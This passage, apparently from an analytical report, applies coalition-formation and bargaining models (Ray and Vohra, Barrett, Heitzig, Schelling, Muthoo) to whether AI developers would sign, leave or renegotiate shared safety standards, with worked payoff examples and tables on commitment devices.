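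With five developers, staying out is less attractive. If one stayed out, one of the other four would too, and the first outsider would get $1 + 1 + 9 - 0.5 = 10.5$. Forming a pair would give it 11, a coalition of three 8.5, and a coalition of four 9. If all five sign, each gets 12.5, more than any of these alternatives, so they all sign.

With six developers, the first can count on the other five to sign without it, so it stays out. The same method gives the rest of the table.

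| Developers | Coalitions, in order of formation | Payoff per member | Payoff if all signed | Total effort | Total effort if all signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 1, then 3 | 9.5 and 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 1, then 5 | 25.5 and 13.5 | 18 | 26 | 36 |
| 7 | 2, then 5 | 27 and 16.5 | 24.5 | 29 | 49 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

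These results match those of Ray and Vohra, who find that the next sizes at which everyone signs are 13 and 20. The sizes follow the Fibonacci sequence through 13, but the next Fibonacci number is 21.

They also prove a shortcut for finding the coalitions in larger groups. It subtracts from $n$ the largest size below $n$ at which everyone signs, then repeats with what is left. Each number subtracted is the size of one coalition. For 12 developers, this gives coalitions of 8, 3 and 1. The smallest coalition forms first, and its single member gets 73.5. That developer stays out because each would get only 72 if all 12 signed.

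Cooperation never fails completely in this model, because if every developer stayed out, all would be equally badly off and each would gain from a proposal that everyone sign. Ray and Vohra show that the largest coalition always contains more than half the developers and that no two coalitions are the same size. A group of 100 developers can form at most seven coalitions. With the costs used here, the developers always get more than a third of the greatest total payoff they could achieve, and at least 79 percent of it when there are eight or fewer of them.

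These payoffs leave out the public, which would care more about total effort, and total effort falls further than the payoffs do. Seven developers get about 80 percent of the payoff they could have had but make only 59 percent of the effort.

### Why the exact numbers are fragile

The result for four developers depends on how the tie with three developers is broken. Suppose an indifferent developer chooses the smaller coalition instead. With three developers, one then stays out and the other two sign. With four, a developer that stayed out would get $1 + 1 + 4 - 0.5 = 5.5$ instead of 9.5, because only two of the other three would sign. Forming a pair would still give it 6, so its best choice is a coalition of all four, which gives each developer 8. If ties always go to the smaller coalition, everyone signs when there are two, four or seven developers, but not when there are three, five, six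 or eight.

Ray and Vohra have a reason to favour the larger coalition. In the general version of their model, developers bargain over shares and discount later payoffs, so a proposer can keep slightly more than an equal share. If three developers have a discount factor of 0.99, the first gets about 4.53 by proposing that all three sign, compared with 4.5 alone. This advantage of about 0.03 is small enough that if a lone outsider also won customers worth 0.1 from its more cautious rivals, one developer would stay out when there are three, though all would sign when there are four.

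A developer that can irrevocably stay out before the others have signed may do so if it expects them to cooperate without it. It will sign if it expects that its refusal would stop the others from cooperating. The better the others are at cooperating, the more tempting it is to stay out. This reasoning is more reliable than the exact group sizes, so it would be a mistake to conclude that five AI developers will agree on a standard and six will not.

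### The comparison with cartels

Bloch applied his model to Cournot competition, in which firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce. Firms can form cartels to produce less and charge more. If there are $K$ sellers, counting each cartel as one, each seller earns a profit of $1/(K+1)^2$ in suitable units. Members of a cartel split its profit equally.

*A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999) uses a cartel of three firms to show why a player has to look beyond the immediate effect of leaving. Each firm earns 1/12 in the cartel. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, it would earn 1/9 and they would earn 1/18 each. But the other two would split up, because they could then earn 1/16 each. The firm that left would also earn 1/16, which is less than it earned in the cartel.

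With ten firms, one stays out and the other nine form a cartel. The outsider earns 1/9 and each member earns 1/81, less than the 1/40 each firm would earn in a cartel of all ten. The nine still join because if one more stayed out, the remaining eight would compete with each other and every firm would earn 1/121. So firms stay out until one more refusal would prevent the cartel from forming.

The cartel example differs from the safety example mainly in large groups. Ray and Vohra show that a full cartel forms only when there are four firms or fewer, and that larger industries always have a single cartel with some firms outside it. The number outside grows slowly, reaching eight in an industry of 100. In the safety example, everyone signs again when there are five, eight, 13 or 20 developers.

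A firm outside a cartel also takes business from the members. The worked example leaves out this kind of gain, so it probably understates an AI developer's incentive to stay out.

### Who makes the next proposal

In the models so far, whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, which gives a developer some power whenever it receives an invitation. Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993), in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, studied patient players who bargain over both membership and shares, and found that agreement can come late and that players can form a small coalition even when a larger one would produce more. In some cases this happens only for certain orders of proposers, and in others for all of them.

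In an example from Ray and Vohra's 1999 paper, the coalition that forms depends on who proposes first. Suppose developers A and B would gain a total of 3 from a common testing programme, and adding a smaller developer, C, would raise the total to 4. No other coalition produces anything. If A or B proposes first, the two of them sign and leave C out, but if C proposes first, all three sign.

With a discount factor of 0.9, C would offer A and B about 1.42 each and keep 1.16. Since C can get that much whenever it proposes, it would refuse any offer from A below $0.9 \times 1.16$, or about 1.04. But C adds only 1 to the total, so its power to hold out for more makes A better off without it.

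Okada (1996), in *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*, drew each proposer at random instead. Ray and Vohra report that this rules out delay in games where merging two groups never lowers their combined gains and outsiders' payoffs do not depend on who merges. It also helps C in the example. If C refuses an offer, it now has only a one-in-three chance of making the next one, so it will accept less. With the same discount factor of 0.9, all three developers sign about 97 percent of the time.

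Delay is more likely when the last developer to commit does best. Ray and Vohra give an example with five players. If four of them sign, they get 1.5 each and the one left out gets 2. If the players split into coalitions of three and two, the three get 1 each and the two get 4 each. In one equilibrium, a single player makes offers that it knows the others will reject, until the other four sign without it. In another, two players hold out this way and do much better. They only have to stall for long enough, without announcing that they will never join, and this may be hard to tell apart from ordinary slow negotiation.

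Nobody sets the order in which AI developers speak, and any of them could declare at any time that it will never sign. In the example with four developers, the first to declare this gets 9.5, while a developer that signs after another has refused gets 5.5. Developers could therefore rush to refuse first. If two refused at the same time, the other two would still sign with each other, but the outsiders would get only 5.5 each and the signatories 4 each. All four would do better in the grand coalition, where each gets 8.

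Zhang and Xue (2012) kept agreements irreversible but replaced the fixed order with bidding, which determines both the proposals and the payments between players. They found that this makes an efficient outcome easier to reach. AI developers have no such auction, and they may not agree on an order of proposals either. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) argues more broadly that the predictions of models like Bloch's and Ray and Vohra's are sensitive to a bargaining procedure that outsiders can rarely observe. This criticism seems right, and it is another reason to trust the logic of these models more than the coalition sizes they predict.

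### Unequal developers and side payments

In the worked example, the developers cannot prevent the split by paying the would-be outsider to sign. Any of the four could be the one to stay out and get 9.5, so each would want at least that much to sign. Together they would want at least 38, but the grand coalition produces only 32. This is why Ray and Vohra get the same coalitions whether they assume equal sharing or let identical players bargain over shares.

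Payments can matter when developers differ. Suppose there are three developers, and C cares half as much about safety as A and B do, so its benefit from total effort $Z$ is $Z/2$. If all three follow the standard that maximises their combined payoff, each makes an effort of 2.5. A and B get about 4.38 each, and C gets 0.63. If C stays out, A and B adopt a weaker standard of 2 and C makes an effort of 0.5. C then gets 2.13, and A and B get 2.5 each. C does so much better by staying out that a different tie-breaking rule would not change its choice.

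A and B could get C to sign by paying it a total of 1.6. C would then get about 2.23, and A and B would keep about 3.58 each. Neither A nor B would do better by being the one to stay out, since it would get 3.5 even if the other two signed. A and B could pay in computing power or by covering a larger share of the testing costs. So a deal that includes everyone may be possible when a developer is reluctant because it cares less and the others know this. The danger is that other developers would pretend to be less worried than they are to get paid too.

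The example also assumes that one developer's extra effort can make up for another's carelessness. That is reasonable for published safety research, which everyone can use, but less so if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe that harms them all. Suppose each of four developers gets four times the lowest effort anyone makes, minus its own costs. If they all choose an effort of 4, each gets 8, as before. But an outsider that chooses an effort of 1 now gets only 3.5, and no level of effort would give it more than 8. It therefore gains nothing by staying out, and the developers are in an assurance game instead.

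Real safety work probably includes both sharing research and preventing reckless training runs, and the free-riding problem may be worse for sharing research. A developer that doubts a catastrophe will happen could still be tempted to free-ride on both.

### Can an outsider refuse for good?

Once one of the four developers has committed to staying out, all four would gain by undoing the commitment. The outsider gets 9.5 and the other three get 5.5 each, for a total of 26, while the grand coalition would produce 32. Ray and Vohra point out that the three could offer the outsider 14 to join, which would leave 6 for each of them. The outsider would want to accept, so it will stay out permanently only if it cannot reverse its commitment.

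In the pollution example, a region might build factories that lack pollution controls and would be too expensive to tear down. The closest equivalent for an AI developer might be long contracts that require it to release models faster than the agreed safeguards allow. A public statement that it will never sign would be much easier to take back.

If the outsider can reverse its commitment at a moderate cost, Ray and Vohra expect it to join eventually. But it has to stay out first, because only then do the others have a reason to give it 14. Before anyone has committed, no developer would accept 8 when it could get 9.5 by refusing. Until the outsider joined, it would have only its own safeguards, and the other three would follow a weaker standard than all four would have chosen. With pollution, this delay might mean a few dirtier years, but with AI it could be much worse if a catastrophe in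 the meantime made renegotiation impossible.

In their survey *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) conclude that inefficient outcomes are a robust possibility when agreements bind permanently, and that renegotiation can fix this under some conditions but not in general. Like Rubinstein, they assume that the parties keep their agreements.

Even a commitment that a developer can freely reverse could affect the terms. A developer could declare that it will not sign unless the deal gives it more than it would get by staying out. Ray and Vohra argue in their 2001 paper that everyone would eventually sign but share the gains unequally. The developer that refused first would get the most, and its larger share would come from the developers that had been willing to sign from the start.

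## What changes when members can leave or renegotiate?

The coalitions in the previous section hold together because nobody can leave them. Under most voluntary agreements, a developer can sign a shared standard this year and withdraw next year, and developers that dislike their deal can negotiate a new one. Coalitions tend to be smaller when members can leave, but renegotiation can enlarge them.

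### When anyone can leave

The usual test for whether a coalition survives free exit comes from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) considered an industry where some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the others take that price and sell as much as they like. A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving while the other members stay (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability).

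Outsiders always earn more than members in this model, because they sell at the same high price without holding back output. A member does not always gain by leaving, though, because its departure lowers the price and it then earns less than the outsiders did before. With a finite number of identical firms, some cartel is always stable. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm. If no outsider would gain by joining, that cartel is stable. If one would, it joins and would not want to leave again, so the larger cartel is internally stable. The same test then applies to the larger cartel, and the process ends at the latest when every firm has joined.

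A coalition may stop growing very early. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' numerical example, the only stable cartel has three members, however many more firms the industry has.

The safety example from the previous section also stops at three. Each developer there gets the total safety effort minus half the square of its own effort. A coalition of $k$ members chooses an effort of $k$ each, and outsiders choose 1. With $n$ developers, a member gets $n-k+\tfrac{1}{2}k^2$ and an outsider gets $n-k+k^2-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If a member leaves, the remaining $k-1$ members lower their effort to $k-1$ each, so it prefers to stay only if

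$$n-k+\tfrac{1}{2}k^2 \;\ge\; n-(k-1)+(k-1)^2-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

This simplifies to $k^2-4k+3\le 0$, or $(k-1)(k-3)\le 0$, so a coalition can have at most three members. The total number of developers cancels out. The table shows the case of five developers.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member would get by leaving | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
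| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 12.5 | none | 16.5 | 25 |

A member of the coalition of three is indifferent about leaving, so a coalition of two is also stable if indifferent outsiders stay out. Both outcomes are poor compared with full membership. If no one could leave, all five developers would sign and get 12.5 each, more than even the free riders get when three sign. The loss is much larger with 20 developers. Three sign, and total effort is 26 instead of the 400 it would be if all signed. The members get 21.5 each, barely more than the 19.5 they would get with no agreement.

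Economists reached similar conclusions about environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses one model in which countries decide whether to join and another in which they interact repeatedly. Both models indicate that treaties can do little good when many countries share the resource. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco) likewise finds that stable coalitions exist but include only a few countries.

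The 1993 version of their paper adds that members can pay more countries to join, perhaps even all of them, but this requires some form of commitment. The table shows why payments may not be enough. A coalition of four gets 36 in total, but each member could get 10.5 by leaving. The four would need 42 between them to stay, so no division of the 36 will keep them all in.

AI has only a few leading developers, so Barrett's warning about large numbers of parties applies less strongly. If there were four developers, three would sign. But even with five, letting members leave freely would cut total effort by more than half.

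### What the others do after someone leaves

Internal stability assumes that when one member leaves, the others stay. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the pessimistic view of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco with an optimistic one, in which a treaty that includes everyone can be stable. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a member leaves.

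Suppose all five developers have signed and one leaves, giving up a payoff of 12.5. If the other four stay together, it gets 16.5, so it gains by leaving. If they stop cooperating altogether, it gets only 4.5. If each of the four instead reconsiders its own membership, one more leaves, the other three stay, and the first to leave gets 10.5, which is less than it had as a member.

This last possibility seems the most realistic, because no developer has to carry out a threat against its own interest. It makes the coalition of five stable if the developers are patient enough. If the second departure comes one round after the first, the first developer to leave gets 16.5 for one round and 10.5 in every later round. That is better for the developer than a steady 12.5 only if its discount factor is below two thirds. A slower reaction makes leaving more attractive, because each round then lasts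 longer.

The grand coalition can break up even when developers look ahead. With six developers, one can leave and get 25.5 instead of 18. The other five stay together if they are patient, because they know a second departure would soon lead to a third. Developers who look ahead can do much better than they would with a coalition of three, but whether all of them sign depends on how many there are, as it did when joining was irreversible.

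### A broad standard or a strict one

A coalition could also keep more members by asking less of them. In later work on treaties, Barrett describes this as a choice between narrow but deep agreements and broad but shallow ones.

The safety example can show how this works. Suppose the members follow a formula instead of choosing the standard that is best for them. Each makes an effort of 1, plus $a$ for every other member. If $a$ is 1, this is the same standard as before. If $a$ is smaller, the standard is weaker for any given number of members. The test for internal stability now becomes

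$$a(k-1)\le 2$$

With $a=1$, three developers sign. With $a=\tfrac{1}{2}$, all five can sign. Each then makes an effort of 3, well short of the ideal 5, and gets a payoff of 10.5. Total effort is 15, compared with 11 when only three sign. The three that would have signed anyway do better, and the two that would have stayed out do no worse.

The formula holds the coalition together only because the standard loosens when a member leaves. If the members kept an effort of $z$ regardless of their number, any member would gain $(z-1)^2/2$ by leaving, so even a mild standard would lose its members. But loosening the standard may not be credible. If one of the five left, the other four would have to reduce their effort from 3 to 2.5 under the formula, when they would rather raise it to 4. They would need to commit in advance to loosening the standard, for example with a clause that suspends it if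 too few developers take part.

Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, also favour broad agreements. In their model, members take only partial account of one another's interests, and a coalition can start small and grow large. The broad, shallow agreements do not last as long as narrow, deep ones, but they leave everyone better off.

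This is less reassuring for AI than for pollution. Each tonne of pollution avoided does some good, whereas safeguards that are slightly too weak to contain a dangerous model may do almost none. A broad standard could also give false comfort if its members thought it was stricter than it was. Another approach is to divide the problem. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. Similarly, if developers all wanted a strict rule on protecting their models from theft, they could adopt one without waiting to agree on when to pause training.

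### Renegotiating by consent

An agreement can be hard to leave but still open to change if all its members consent. In the previous section's four-developer example, the three that signed could then pay the outsider to join.

Reversible commitments help when they let developers enlarge a coalition that is too small. They hurt when a member loses little by leaving and the others carry on without it. This happens with five developers, where binding commitments would have got everyone to sign. A standard could keep the benefit and avoid the harm by letting outsiders join at any time but letting members leave only with the others' consent.

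Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter showed in 1998 that renegotiation leads to full cooperation if agreements don't affect outsiders, though players may get there in stages. Safety standards do affect outsiders. Kyle Hyndman and Debraj Ray allowed for such effects in 2007, in a model where changing an agreement requires the consent of everyone who signed it. They found that three players eventually reach an efficient outcome, but that in some games four players never do. In 2005, Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel had traced a similar problem to players who can move away from an efficient arrangement at others' expense and then demand payment to restore it.

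These three models specify who can make proposals and when. Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray's 2003 model instead lets any group change the current arrangement in each period if its members expect to do better in the long run, and those expectations must be correct. Heitzig builds on their framework and asks whether the grand coalition forms and whether it lasts.

### Agreements inside agreements

In Heitzig's model, both individual players and coalitions can sign agreements. For example, A and B might agree on a standard and then, as a pair, sign a wider agreement with C. The order of signing matters because the members of each new agreement share what it adds to the payoffs they would get without it.

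One of his examples has three players and the same payoffs as the safety example. If all three sign at once, each gets 4.5. If A and B sign first, they get 3 each and C gets 4.5. When C joins later, the total rises from 10.5 to 13.5. Splitting the extra 3 equally gives A and B 4 each and C 5.5, so C gains by waiting. A and B could respond by cancelling their agreement and starting again. They would get only 2.5 each for one period, but this would be worth it if their discount factor was above 0.75 and all three then signed together.

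Heitzig compares two rules for cancelling an agreement. Unanimous termination requires the consent of everyone in the outermost agreement affected, while unilateral termination lets any member of an agreement cancel it. Cancelling an inner agreement also cancels every wider agreement that contains it, because one of the parties to the wider agreement no longer exists. Heitzig considers the unilateral rule more realistic for states, since most treaties have a withdrawal clause, and the same seems true for companies.

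Under both rules, players never dissolve the grand coalition once they have formed it. This is easiest to see when everyone must agree to dissolve it. They would all have to gain from doing so, which is impossible because the grand coalition already produces the largest possible total.

When a player can cancel an agreement unilaterally, the argument depends on what that player could have done before signing. Cancelling the outermost agreement returns everyone to the previous situation, which the player had already judged to be worse. If the player would rather cancel an inner agreement, it could have done so before signing the outer one, and would not have signed. The result doesn't depend on how patient the players are.

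A safety standard signed by every developer might still not last, for two reasons. First, unilateral termination in Heitzig's model ends the agreement for everyone, so nobody can leave and then benefit from the others' continued restraint. He does not analyse the case where one developer leaves and the rest carry on, which is how the departing developer earned 16.5 in the example with five. Second, the payoffs in his model depend only on which agreements are in force, whereas a real developer might sign while it was behind and want to leave a year later because it had taken the lead.

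### Does everyone sign in the end?

A grand coalition that would last once formed may still never form. Heitzig proves that it does form if players are impatient enough and every agreement benefits its members, because the immediate gain from signing then outweighs any hope of better terms later. Heitzig also proves that it forms when there are only three players, apart from some exact ties under unilateral termination, and that it forms with any number of players if each prefers the worst version of the grand coalition to the best alternative and no version would be dissolved.

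That last condition is hard to meet. In the three-player example, C gets only 4 in the grand coalition if another player held out, but 4.5 if it stays outside while A and B cooperate. The grand coalition still forms there because three players are too few to keep cycling between coalitions.

When members can leave or renegotiate, even four players might keep signing and cancelling agreements. Heitzig constructed an example in which two pairs, A with B and C with D, do this.

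| Agreements in force | A and B get | C and D get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 each | 112 and 128 |
| A with B | 120 each | 0 each |
| Both pairs | 0 each | 120 each |
| C with D | 0 each | −8 and 8 |

The pairs cycle through these situations in order. A and B sign an agreement to take the gains from C and D, who then sign their own to take them back. A and B cancel their agreement, losing nothing, because they expect C and D to cancel theirs too and give them another chance. The total payoff averages 180 per period, compared with the 256 that the grand coalition would produce.

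Each player would prefer some version of the grand coalition to this cycle, but the versions divide the gains differently. When there are no agreements, the grand coalition would give A and B only 4 each, so they refuse. After A and B have signed, it would give C and D only 4 each, so C and D refuse. The pair that would do badly under the current terms can veto the grand coalition, and the two pairs alternate in that position.

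The example depends on a weaker definition of a worthwhile move than the one Heitzig now uses. The old definition did not let a player propose leaving things as they were. With that option included, players cannot follow a cycle on a fixed schedule. A player's prospects cannot keep improving all the way round a cycle, so at some point the next step would not improve them. The player would then rather stay where it is, and Heitzig's rules give each player's favourite acceptable option some chance of being chosen. A cycle with random steps might still be possible. Heitzig has neither found one nor ruled one out, so whether the grand coalition can fail to form remains open.

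Some evidence suggests that such cycles would be unusual. Before he found the example, Heitzig searched for cycles in two four-player economic models, trying several hundred sets of parameters in each, and every equilibrium he found led to the grand coalition. One model was a version of the safety example with unequal players. The two-pair cycle cannot occur in that model because one pair's agreement does not change what the other pair gains from its own.

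In a model of cartels, free riding delayed the full cartel but did not prevent it. In one case, the least efficient of four firms gets a payoff of 4.31 if all four form a cartel at once, but 4.97 if it lets the other three sign first and then joins them. The full cartel still forms within two steps.

In this model, patience can make full agreement harder to reach. More patient players lose less from another period without full agreement, so they lose less by holding out for better terms. Faster negotiation has the same effect because it shortens each period, and Heitzig notes that automated negotiators would push the process in this direction. He also finds that the problem eases if members divide the long-run gains from an agreement instead of the gains in each period. If every agreement is then worthwhile for its members as a group, the grand coalition always forms, and the number of steps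 is at most one less than the number of players.

All this assumes that players can pay one another without limit. In the three-player example, C's 5.5 includes payments of 0.5 each from A and B. Heitzig reports that without unlimited payments, a grand coalition would still last, but many of the results about its formation would no longer hold. This is a serious limitation for AI developers, because the payments could be large and would go to a competitor that could spend the money on training its next model.

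### How long should an agreement last?

Developers who expect to renegotiate also have to decide how soon. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, show that the possibility of a long agreement can attract members, because the other countries may only be willing to sign one if enough countries take part. This can happen even though a long agreement seems riskier to join than a short one.

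Countries in the model both pollute and invest in green technology. If a treaty can specify everything, including investment, it solves the members' investment problem, but most countries prefer to free-ride. If the treaty cannot specify investment, members face a hold-up problem. A country that has invested heavily can cut its emissions more cheaply, so the others will ask it to do more at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest less when the next negotiation is close.

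A long agreement postpones this problem, and only a large coalition will commit to one. If a country that was expected to join stays out, the others sign a short agreement and hope to include it next time. They also invest less while they wait. The country that stayed out therefore free-rides for less time and gains less from it, so it may be better off joining from the start. Under some conditions, the countries reach the best possible outcome, so leaving investment out of the treaty can help.

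A rough version of this works in the safety example with four developers. If one stays out and the other three make an effort of 3 each, the outsider gets 9.5, compared with 8 if it signs. Now suppose the three sign for only one round, after which all four expect to sign on equal terms. If the three cut their effort below 2.5 each because they are about to renegotiate, the outsider gets less than 8 in that round and has no reason to stay out.

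Developers could face the same hold-up problem. One that has already built good safeguards can meet a strict standard with little extra work, so its rivals may ask it to accept a stricter one. If the standard is up for renewal every few months, a developer that expects such demands may put off building safeguards. This favors long agreements, but only once enough developers have signed, because a long agreement among too few would lock in the partial coalition that renegotiation is supposed to enlarge.

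The effect depends on safeguards being slow to build. Eichner and Kollenbach added to the model a second clean technology that becomes available sooner after investment. Countries do not underinvest in this technology, and if it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and large coalitions are no longer feasible. Some AI safeguards, such as software that monitors how people use a model, probably take months to build, while securing data centres against a determined government could take years. If a developer's rivals mainly needed safeguards that were quick to build, the threat of a short agreement would do little to deter it from staying out.

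## What makes a safety commitment hard to reverse?

In the models so far, a commitment is either permanent or free to undo. Most real commitments fall in between. A developer that goes back on one loses something, such as a deposit or its customers' trust, and this loss is its revocation cost. Developers have some choice over how high that cost is, which affects the terms they can negotiate and whether anyone should expect them to keep to the agreement.

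### Gaining from fewer choices

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that negotiators can gain by limiting their own choices. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. A seller who knows this will not believe a bare claim that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that the price will not exceed $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the refusal to pay it is genuine. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it at that price.

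The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, because the third party gets nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. To prevent this, Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

Staking a reputation on a commitment can make it hard to reverse, just as a bet can. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, until the officials would lose their positions if they accepted less than they had demanded. A developer's leaders could be similarly constrained if their researchers had publicly threatened to resign over a weak standard. A developer that wants a weak standard could use the tactic just as effectively, by promising its investors a release date that strict safeguards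 would make impossible.

Staking one's reputation on a demand works only if outsiders can see both the original demand and the final deal. Schelling noted that parties who fear a stalemate may therefore agree to negotiate in secret. Secret talks would make compromise easier for developers, but the public would learn less about what each had given up.

### When both sides dig in

If both developers try this tactic, they may end up with incompatible demands that neither can drop. Vincent Crawford modelled this danger in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a simpler version. Two parties announce how much they want of a surplus worth 1. If the demands are compatible, they settle. If not, each decides whether to stick to its demand or back down. Backing down will carry either no penalty or a prohibitive one, and neither party knows which when it makes its demand.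 Each later learns its own penalty but not the other's.

Suppose each developer has a 30 percent chance of being unable to back down from its demand. If both planned to ask for 0.5, A could do better by asking for 0.7. When only A is stuck, B gives way and A gets 0.7. When neither is stuck, they split the difference and A gets 0.6. When only B is stuck, A accepts 0.5. When both are stuck, A gets nothing, but this happens only 9 percent of the time. On average A gets about 0.55, compared with the 0.5 it would get by asking for half.

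B has the same reason to ask for more. In one equilibrium, each developer asks for 0.65. They deadlock 9 percent of the time, and each gets 0.455 on average, less than the 0.5 from an even split. Dutta shows that if the chance of being stuck is $q$, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties deadlock with probability $q^2$. If $q$ is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. So commitments that will probably fail can still prevent an agreement, because each side hopes that only its own will hold.

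Dutta is more hopeful about cases where the costs become public before anyone has to back down, as might happen when voters or customers react to a leader's demand. In his model, the costs can take any value in a range, and the parties observe them almost exactly. If both sides face the same cost, they never deadlock. A larger demand leaves the other side less to accept and makes it harder for them to give way, so each side has a reason to ask for less. If the two costs are independent, deadlock is possible only when low costs are fairly likely.

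### How revocation costs change the terms

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each party announces a demand and then incurs a revocation cost if it accepts less. This cost rises with the size of the shortfall, and both sides know the revocation costs from the start. The party with the higher marginal revocation cost gets the larger share.

The formula is simple when costs are linear. Suppose A loses an extra $k_A$ for every unit it accepts below its demand, and B loses $k_B$. Giving up one unit then lowers A's payoff by $1+k_A$ in all. Muthoo assumes that incompatible demands lead to the Nash bargaining solution, with the revocation costs included in the payoffs. In equilibrium, the demands $x_A$ and $x_B$ already match that solution, so neither party gains by asking for more. This requires

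$$\frac{1+k_A}{x_A}=\frac{1+k_B}{x_B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_A=\frac{1+k_A}{2+k_A+k_B}$$

In the earlier example, the developers were dividing $100 million saved by sharing a testing facility. If A would lose $2 for every $1 by which it fell short of its demand, and B would lose nothing, A would ask for $75 million and get it. If B's cost were also $2, they would again split the savings evenly. Neither developer pays a revocation cost in either case, because their demands are compatible.

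*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) replaces the Nash bargaining solution with a single choice between sticking to a demand and backing down. With revocation costs of 2 and 0, A could now get anything from two thirds of the surplus to all of it. With costs of 20 and 10, the range narrows to between about 65 and 68 percent. The exact share therefore depends on what happens after demands clash, but a higher revocation cost still helps the party that has it.

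A commitment that is hard to reverse may partly offset the bargaining weakness of a developer that wants a strict standard and is the most worried about catastrophe. If the developer has built its name on safety, it would lose more than a rival would by accepting a weak standard. But the rival can also make it harder for itself to back down. They could then end up with the terms they would have reached anyway, and with more to lose if either had misjudged the other.

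### Commitments to keep the rule

Developers that have agreed on a standard still need a reason to obey it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 1 by breaking the rule if its rival keeps it, and 2 if its rival breaks it too. Suppose breaking the rule also carries a revocation cost. If that cost is between 1 and 2, each developer does better to keep the rule only if the other does, which makes this an assurance game. If it is above 2, each does better to keep the rule whatever the other does.

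A commitment that is hard to reverse is risky for a developer that makes it alone if its rivals gain by breaking the rule. If A would lose too much by breaking the rule and B would not, B breaks it and gets 4 while A gets 0. In the assurance game, breaking the rule alone is worth only 2, so once B is sure that A will keep the rule, B prefers to keep it too and get 3.

Reversing a commitment can also become more costly over time. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav study players who announce plans before a deadline and can change them at any time, at a cost that grows as the deadline approaches. In their example, a company decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent decides whether to fight it. The entrant gains 3 if the incumbent gives way and loses 10 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent gets 5 if it gives way, 2 if it fights, and at least 10 if nobody enters.

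The incumbent can deter entry even though it gets only 2 from fighting an entrant that stays, compared with 5 from not fighting. The entrant would pay up to 10 to get out of a fight, while the incumbent would pay up to 5 to start one that drives the entrant away. Just before the cost of changing plans reaches 5, the incumbent can therefore switch to fighting and be sure that the entrant will still leave. The entrant foresees this and stays out, so the incumbent never has to prepare for a fight.

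The same method gives a hopeful result for the prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains 1 by breaking the rule while its rival keeps it, so it won't break the rule once the penalty for changing plans rises above 1. Its rival would gain 2 by breaking the rule in response, so it would still respond at any penalty below 2. The rival can therefore respond to any breach that would otherwise be worth making, and both keep the rule. But if keeping the rule alone were worth 1.5 instead of 0, the rival would gain only 0.5 by responding. A developer could then wait until the penalty was between 0.5 and 1 and break the rule without facing a response.

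AI development has some of this structure, because a developer's plans become more expensive to change once it has booked computing power and promised customers a model. The calculation assumes that each side sees the other's changes immediately. Caruana and Einav find that with two players, the order and timing of moves do not affect the outcome as long as both can revise their plans often enough, but this result does not hold in general for larger groups.

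### What developers can tie themselves to

The table lists the main kinds of commitment roughly in order of how hard they are to reverse, from easiest to hardest. The times are estimates and would vary with the details.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | How quickly | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The developer | At once | Journalists and rivals who remember it |
| Published safety framework | The developer | Days or weeks | Anyone who compares the versions |
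| Contract with a customer or auditor | Both parties together, or one that is willing to pay damages | Weeks or months | Perhaps only the parties |
| Corporate governance rule | Directors, or shareholders if their vote is required | Weeks or months | Directors and investors, and the public if the company must disclose it |
| Law against departing from a published framework | The legislature can repeal the law, but the developer may be able to amend the framework | Months or years for the law, days or weeks for the framework | Regulators, journalists and rivals |
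| Limit built into hardware | Whoever can replace the chips or holds a key that lifts the limit | Months to replace chips, minutes with a key | The chipmaker, or inspectors with access |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes a similar progression from publication to contract to law. A developer can publish its decisions and name the people responsible for them without anyone's agreement. A contract can give an outsider the power to stop the developer, and a law can make the arrangement last. The paper reviews fifty older mechanisms for control and finds that almost all started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. That is a reason to start with weak commitments, but it does not show that developers will go on to stronger ones.

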